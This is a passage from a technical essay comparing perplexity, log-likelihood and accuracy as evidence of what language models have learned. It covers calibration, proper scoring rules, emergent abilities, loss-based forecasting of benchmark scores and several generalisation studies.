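Fang and colleagues conclude that the problem is which tokens people average over, not log-likelihood itself. Their remedy, LongPPL, couldn't distinguish models' abilities when each model selected its own key tokens. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), it also often gives unstable scores for documents with fewer than ten key tokens. LongPPL helps little with short texts. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out short chains of reasoning,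 two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity had 0.82.

In a rule-specific test set, the researcher already knows the deciding token and doesn't need a second model to find it. Scoring only that token avoids the dilution that shrank the gap at the verb in the seven-token zebra sentence.

### The price of confidence

Restricting the score to deciding tokens doesn't remove the effect of confidence. Veličković and colleagues analyse this effect with a simplified model that answers two-way questions. It gets a share a of them right, and it always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its loss is −ln c when it is right and −ln(1 − c) when it is wrong, so its log-perplexity is

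L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model with an accuracy of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.70 has a log-perplexity of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or 0.61 nats. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.99 has a log-perplexity of 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 4.605, or 0.93 nats. Choosing by likelihood would therefore select the less accurate model. The more confident model's loss is almost zero on each question it gets right but 4.6 nats on each one it gets wrong, nearly four times the other model's loss per mistake.

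To find how accurate a more confident model has to be, set its log-perplexity equal to that of the first model, L₀, and solve for its accuracy a′ at confidence c′:

a′ = (−ln(1 − c′) − L₀) / ln(c′ / (1 − c′))

The values that satisfy this equation form an equal-perplexity curve. For L₀ = 0.61, the curve passes through these points:

| Confidence | Accuracy needed to match 0.61 nats |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 75.3% |
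| 0.70 | 70.0% |
| 0.80 | 72.0% |
| 0.90 | 77.0% |
| 0.99 | 86.9% |
| 0.999 | 91.2% |

The required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence approaches 1. It also rises as confidence falls below 0.70, because a model with low confidence assigns less probability to the answers it gets right. Such a model can therefore have a worse log-perplexity than a less accurate one. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.60 has a log-perplexity of 0.55 nats, while a model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.80 has a log-perplexity of 0.50 nats.

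A model can have perfect accuracy but a high loss if it gives the right answer only slightly more probability than the wrong one. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set a transformer's weights by hand so that it decides whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. It is right for strings of any length, but its confidence shrinks towards one half as the string grows. For 99 bits, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers differ by less than 0.0002 nats, so its loss is about 0.69 nats, almost the same as for a coin toss.

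### A parity model during training

Veličković and colleagues used the same problem, known as parity, to see how often likelihood and accuracy rank real models differently. They trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits, using a set-up from *What makes a good feedforward computational graph?* (2025). After each bit, the model predicts the parity of the string so far. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps, then tested each one on new strings of the lengths used in training and on strings of 128 bits.

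On the familiar lengths, log-perplexity and the accuracy score had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower log-perplexity were nearly always more accurate. On the 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so lower log-perplexity tended to go with lower accuracy. The most accurate checkpoint on those strings had one of the highest log-perplexities and was among the most confident, as measured by the average entropy of its predictions.

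All the checkpoints came from one training run, so the experiment gives little idea of how common a positive correlation is. Their accuracies on long strings may also have differed only because some checkpoints got the early positions right. Suppose a checkpoint gets the first 16 positions right and guesses the other 112, with 99% confidence at every position. If every position counts, its accuracy is 56% and its log-perplexity about 2.0 nats. A checkpoint that gives both answers equal probability everywhere has an accuracy of 50% and a log-perplexity of 0.69 nats. The first has both higher accuracy and higher log-perplexity, although neither can solve parity for long strings. Confident errors raise log-perplexity whether or not this explains the differences in accuracy.

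Rule-specific test sets are out-of-distribution by construction, so the same thing can happen there. A model can keep lowering its loss on ambiguous training data by becoming more confident, and it gets no training signal to be less confident about the new sentences.

This also affects the check suggested earlier, that the better-scoring rule should at least beat guessing. A model that follows the hierarchical rule on 80% of test pairs, with a confidence of 0.99 on every pair, has a loss of 0.93 nats on the hierarchical answers, which is worse than the 0.69 nats from guessing evenly between two verbs. It would need to follow the rule on about 85% of pairs to pass. Anyone who sees a model fail the check should therefore look at its contrastive accuracy before concluding that it follows neither rule.

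### The case for likelihood

Statisticians value likelihood because it is a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast p once the outcome is known. Let S(p, q) be the average penalty for forecast p when outcomes really follow the probabilities q. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it, the rule is proper if

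S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. A forecaster then does best by reporting exactly what they believe. NLL is strictly proper because the excess penalty S(p, q) − S(q, q) is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the forecast is exactly right. Accuracy is proper, but not strictly. A forecaster who thinks that rain has a 60% chance loses no accuracy by announcing 99%.

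In the two-way example, log-perplexity is lowest for a given accuracy when confidence equals accuracy. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If the model with 80% accuracy were calibrated, its log-perplexity would be 0.50 nats, lower than the less accurate model's 0.61. Its overconfidence adds another 0.43 nats. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls the 0.50 nats refinement error and the 0.43 nats calibration error.

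Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, multiplies all of a model's log-probabilities by one constant and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. A constant of 0.30 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.80 without changing which answer ranks first. Researchers normally choose the constant on held-out data with known answers, which is hard to do with rule-specific test sets. Fitting it to the hierarchical answers would assume those answers are correct. Fitting it to ambiguous data, where a trained model is almost always right, would not reduce its confidence on the new sentences.

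Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often well calibrated, but that overconfidence remains common after several passes and after fine-tuning. Small transformers in experiments on candidate rules usually see their data many times, as the verb-agreement models did, so they may also be overconfident.

Overconfidence is also a fault in itself, and accuracy does not measure it. Suppose someone samples ten answers to each question and can recognise a right one. The model with 70% accuracy and 70% confidence would give at least one right answer to 99% of the questions. The model with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence would do so for only 82%, because it nearly always repeats its mistakes. With a single sample per question, the second model does better, at 79% against 58%. The first model has the higher likelihood, so ranking by likelihood picks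 the better model for ten samples but not for one.

Likelihood also depends on how strong a preference is. Suppose a model divides all its probability between the right verb and the wrong one. The item is correct under contrastive accuracy whether the right verb gets 0.51 or 0.99, but the loss is 0.67 nats in the first case and 0.01 nats in the second.

A strictly proper scoring rule guarantees only that a perfect forecast scores best. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper. It averages 0.210 for the model with 70% accuracy and 0.196 for the one with 80%, so unlike likelihood, it ranks the more accurate model first. The Brier score never exceeds 1 for a two-way question, whereas NLL has no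 upper limit, so much of the disagreement in this example comes from how heavily the logarithm penalises a confident mistake.

### Comparing two rules within one model

So far, we have compared two models on one set of answers. A test of candidate rules instead compares two sets of answers under one model, which avoids much of this problem.

In the copying example, the model's low log-perplexity on β hides its mistake. Comparing how probable the two strings are as answers to the prompt β reveals it. The total NLL is 7.9 nats for the correct copy and 1.0 for α, so the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability. Dividing both totals by 1,000 makes the gap look tiny but cannot reverse it.

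Uniform overconfidence can't reverse the result either. Suppose a model chooses the hierarchical verb in a share a of matched pairs, always with confidence c, and gives the linear verb the remaining probability. On the linear test set its right and wrong answers change places, and the gap in mean NLL is

L_lin − L_hier = (2a − 1) ln(c / (1 − c))

If the model has some confidence in its choices (c is above one half), the gap is positive exactly when a is above one half. The two models from the earlier example have gaps of 0.34 and 2.76 nats, which both correctly favour the hierarchical rule. In real models with many possible tokens, temperature scaling also can't change the sign of the average gap, because it multiplies every gap at the deciding token by the same constant.

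The size of the gap still depends on both accuracy and confidence. A model that chooses the hierarchical verb in 60% of pairs with a confidence of 0.999 has a gap of 1.38 nats. One that chooses it in 90% of pairs with a confidence of 0.70 has a gap of only 0.68 nats. Concluding that the first model prefers the hierarchical rule more strongly would repeat the mistake of comparing models by perplexity. The same problem arises when comparing checkpoints of one run as the model grows more confident.

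This protection is weaker when the test sets contain different sentences, because one set may be easier to predict. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same warning about comparing weather forecasts for different places. One possible correction is to subtract a fixed baseline for each sentence, which keeps the score proper. Meteorologists often divide by the score of a reference forecast instead, but this generally makes the score improper.

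Even on matched pairs, accuracy and average log-probability can favour different rules if the model is much more confident on some pairs than on others. Suppose a model gives the hierarchical verb a log-probability 0.5 nats higher than the linear verb in 80% of pairs, and 4 nats lower in the other 20%. Contrastive accuracy is 80% for the hierarchical rule, but the average gap favours the linear rule by 0.4 nats. If sampling were restricted to the two verbs, the model would produce each about half the time across all the pairs. The gaps on individual pairs would show the conflict.

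## Is held-out likelihood or accuracy better evidence of a learned capability?

Accuracy on generated answers is better evidence that a model can do a task now, because the model has to produce the right answer over every alternative. Likelihood is better evidence of progress, because the probability of the right answer can rise a long way before the model gives that answer. Contrastive accuracy falls between the two, because it compares likelihoods but scores the result as a yes or no.

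Suppose three checkpoints of a model have to multiply 27 by 43. The contrastive test compares the correct answer, 1161, with a wrong one, 1171.

| Checkpoint | Probability of 1161 | Probability of 1171 | Most probable answer | NLL of 1161 | Contrastive test | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 1000 (0.10) | 9.21 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Middle | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1081 (0.30) | 3.91 | Right | Wrong |
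| Late | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1161 (0.60) | 0.51 | Right | Right |

The middle checkpoint passes the contrastive test, yet it answers 1081 under greedy decoding and would produce 1161 in only one random sample in 50. Its NLL is 5.3 nats lower than the early checkpoint's, an improvement that doesn't appear in the accuracy of the generated answers.

The gain in likelihood doesn't show what the model has learned, though. A model that had learned only that the answer has four digits could spread its probability evenly over all 9,000 four-digit numbers, for an NLL of 9.1 nats. If it had also learned that the answer must end in 1, because 7 × 3 is 21, its NLL would fall to 6.8, but it still couldn't multiply 27 by 43. A well-chosen wrong option such as 1171 helps here, because it also ends in 1 and so can't be rejected by its last digit alone.

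### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing metrics

The choice of measure is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, especially when accuracy stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises steeply. Such jumps worry safety researchers because a dangerous ability could appear without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jump often results from the choice of metric.

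Their argument assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, for instance as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability p of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which also changes smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and mistakes are independent of each other, then

exact match ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

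For an answer of five digits, with one token per digit, these formulas give:

| Probability of getting each digit right | NLL per digit | Expected wrong digits | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 16.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59.0% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

If answers have five digits and errors on each digit are independent, raising per-digit accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 removes one wrong digit per answer on average, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first improvement adds 3 percentage points of exact match and the second adds 42. Small test sets sharpen the contrast. With 100 questions, a model with a per-digit accuracy of 0.3 has a 78% chance of getting no exact matches, so it looks as if it can't do the task at all.

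Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplication and addition. Exact-match scores rose abruptly with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the improvement with size was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model had an exact-match score above chance.

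Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of those reports used either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, though that share partly depends on how many tasks used these two metrics overall. In a more direct test, they switched to the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks, and the jumps in performance disappeared.

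Multiple-choice accuracy needs a separate explanation because scoring a single choice doesn't involve multiplying probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such scores as the share of cases in which a continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. With two options, the quantity is the log-probability of the right option minus that of the wrong one, and the threshold is zero. If these differences are normally distributed over the questions with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, raising their mean from −1 to 1 increases accuracy from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 5 nats, the same rise increases accuracy only from 42% to 58%. A steep accuracy curve can therefore mean that the questions are similarly difficult.

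Exact match is still a reasonable metric, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that the gains are unpredictable, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that they do not argue against using such metrics.

### Jumps under continuous measures

The argument holds only if the loss on the task's own tokens falls smoothly, and a smooth fall in total loss doesn't guarantee this. A model might learn a thousand skills abruptly but at different times, each lowering the average loss by a thousandth of a nat, and the total loss curve would still look smooth. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp rises in the probability of the correct token while total loss fell smoothly, and explains them in a similar way. Overwriting the activity of a few attention heads also brought out a capability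 before the model would have shown it by itself, which suggests that those heads were the missing part.

The best-known reply to the metric argument is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compares checkpoints by pretraining loss instead of size on exam questions in English and Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. All-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain this threshold, since two of the three measures are continuous. The paper proposes calling an ability emergent if models with lower pretraining loss have it and models with higher loss don't.

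A continuous measure can still exaggerate a jump. In the multiplication example, the probability of 1161 rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 and then to 0.60. On a graph from 0 to 1, the first rise is almost invisible and the second is steep. Yet the first is the larger gain in log-likelihood, at 5.3 nats against 3.4. Plotting log-likelihood as well would show whether the model had been improving all along. The problem is smaller for four-option multiple-choice exams if one rescales the options' probabilities to sum to 1, because a model that guesses would then give the right answer a probability of about 0.25.

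*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that results from different seeds can fall into two separate groups, as they did for the partly reinitialised copies of Qwen. The review leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms, and likelihood alone can't answer that question either.

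### How well loss predicts benchmark results

Developers would like to forecast a large model's abilities from cheaper runs, but benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, or fall and then rise. Many forecasts therefore predict the loss, which is easier, and then estimate benchmark scores from it. This works well when the pretraining data stay the same.

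Likelihood is particularly useful for tasks that small models almost always fail. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* measures it on school mathematics, trivia and programming problems as the number of bits the model needs per byte of the correct response. This score was still informative where accuracy was no better than guessing.

Lower pretraining loss goes with better task performance in some fields, but not reliably in others. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) compared 141 checkpoints on each of two tasks. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss were consistently better at filtering out unwanted background events after fine-tuning. The paper limits this conclusion to its own model family and benchmarks. That limit seems justified, because *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that larger models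 and more data lowered pretraining loss while results on chemistry tasks varied widely. In machine translation, quality can fall while the loss is still improving, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

Such failures have at least two causes. First, the usual forecast fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy, which assumes that the average contains everything relevant to the task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) drops this assumption and predicts accuracy from individual token losses. Second, multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the probability of the right answer, 1161, doubles while that of the wrong answer, 1171, triples, the loss on the right answer improves but the model may start to fail the contrastive test.

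### Lower perplexity without better generalisation

Forecasts of benchmark scores concern general ability, and average loss can be an even worse guide to whether a model has learned a particular rule. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, made 15 versions of a Wikipedia corpus, each with a particular construction removed. One version had no subjects containing a prepositional phrase, so a model trained on it had to learn from other sentences that "a sketch of lights doesn't appear" is better than "a sketch of lights don't appear". They trained LSTMs and transformers with about 68 million parameters on every version, with five seeds each, and tested them on matched sentence pairs.

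| Measure, averaged over corpora | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text | 47.13 | 53.56 |
| Contrastive accuracy on the missing constructions | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Change in that accuracy caused by filtering | −4.62 points | −5.41 points |

The transformers had lower perplexity on every corpus, but neither difference in accuracy was significant. Averaging also hides large differences in both directions. When the corpus had no prepositional phrases in subjects, the LSTMs lost 23.2 points on the matching test and the transformers lost 7.9. When it had no sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain", the LSTMs lost 6.9 points and the transformers lost 29.3.

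Patil and colleagues conclude that perplexity doesn't predict how well a model generalises from indirect evidence. That claim rests on only two architectures, and a non-significant difference between them doesn't prove that they generalise equally well. The transformers' advantage in perplexity was also specific to Wikipedia text. Among models trained on the unfiltered corpus, the LSTMs had slightly lower perplexity on the grammatical test sentences (49.1 against 50.4).

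Contrastive accuracy also missed an effect in this experiment. On pairs such as "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" and "Ann thinks that herself looks like Sue", both architectures scored 100% with or without filtering. But the average gap in log-probability between the two sentences fell from 8.3 to 4.9 for the LSTMs and from 8.3 to 4.5 for the transformers. Filtering weakened the preference considerably, but the gap had been so wide that accuracy did not change.

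### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

A model can also predict its data almost perfectly without having the generalisation researchers hoped for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for held-out systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

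Under Newton's laws, a planet's motion depends on masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test whether the model was inclined to use these quantities, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of them, then examined how it extrapolated. It often gave similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in similar states.

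They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of gravity and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the errors.

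Models fine-tuned to reconstruct the board in the game Othello from a list of moves gave a similar result. They often placed pieces wrongly, yet the boards they produced frequently allowed exactly the right set of next moves. A model can predict legal moves without telling apart two boards that allow the same moves.

More held-out orbits would not have exposed the problem. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton derived them from forces. These are in effect two candidate rules, and they predict the same path for a single planet circling a sun, so ordinary test orbits fit both.

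In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) steered transformers towards one account or the other by replacing the tokens with continuous coordinates, adding noise during training and varying how many past positions the model could use. They then used a linear formula to predict physical quantities from the network's activations. With 100 past positions, R² (the share of variation explained) was about 0.998 for the shape of the ellipse and about 0.9 for the forces. With only two positions, it was 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

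The models with longer contexts had lower prediction errors, so choosing a model by its error would have favoured ellipses over forces. But reading a quantity off the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. Ellipses also correctly describe these orbits, and their weakness would show only on other tasks, such as calculating a force.

### Which tokens drive a preference

Even when two sentences are matched, a model can favour the correct one for the wrong reason. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens produce the difference in perplexity in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* One of their prompts presents "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" as an ambiguous sentence and "Andrei approached the person who had a green chair" as its unambiguous counterpart. A second prompt is false because it swaps the two sentences. A model is correct if it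 gives the true prompt lower perplexity. If it is correct for the intended reason, most of the difference should come from what Prins and colleagues call pivotal tokens, the words that distinguish the two sentences.

The tests covered four open models with three to seven billion parameters. The pivotal tokens had more influence than other tokens, but generally didn't explain the whole difference, though they sometimes did in tests of ambiguity. They explained at most half of it in tests of reflexive pronouns and of whether a noun was a plausible doer of an action. Accuracy was not correlated with the share that the pivotal tokens explained, so a high score didn't indicate that the model had relied on the expected words.

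Prins and colleagues infer that the models use other cues as well. They may be right, but even an ideal model would change its predictions for the words after a pivotal token, because their context has changed. The scale also matters, because perplexity for one token is 1 divided by its probability. A fall in probability from 0.010 to 0.005 raises perplexity by 100, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 raises it by only 8.9. In log-probability, the second change is larger, at 2.20 nats against 0.69. Improbable words elsewhere in a prompt can therefore outweigh a clear preference at the pivotal token, and repeating the analysis with log-probabilities would make it more convincing.

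### Accuracy, prompts and preparation

Accuracy has the same weakness whenever a wrong rule gives right answers, as the first-noun shortcut does for main verbs. It can also change with irrelevant features of the prompt. As a check on their method, Prins and colleagues paired lists of nonsense words with lists that contained one real word. Accuracy was high when the all-nonsense list came first and dropped when it came second. The real word accounted for most of the perplexity difference in both orders, so the token-level measure was more stable here.

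A low score may only mean that a model has had little training on the task. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Snell and colleagues that fine-tuning can let smaller models use abilities they already have. Conversely, a weaker model may score well because its training data included similar questions.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it. They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement between rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.52 means two rankings agree on 76% of pairs, ignoring ties.

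| Rankings compared | Models as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark and another | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity and a benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Average perplexity and average benchmark score | 0.55 | 0.84 |

One study measured perplexity on encyclopedia articles, online questions and answers, and scientific papers, all from 2025 and newer than the models. For models that had only been pretrained, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation (τ) of 0.78. For models also trained to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51. Instruction training tends to raise benchmark scores while worsening perplexity on general text.

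Much of the apparent conflict between perplexity and benchmarks therefore arises because models are unevenly prepared for the benchmarks. However, Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning went wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and this may have raised the agreement. The study also provides little evidence about answers that models have to generate, because 22 of the 24 benchmarks score listed answers by their likelihood.

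Fine-tuning a model before testing it also shifts the measurement from what the model can do now to what it can readily learn, much as description length does. This is useful for a developer choosing a model to adapt, but not for testing which rule a model has learned from ambiguous data, because training questions that fit only one of the rules would teach the model that rule.
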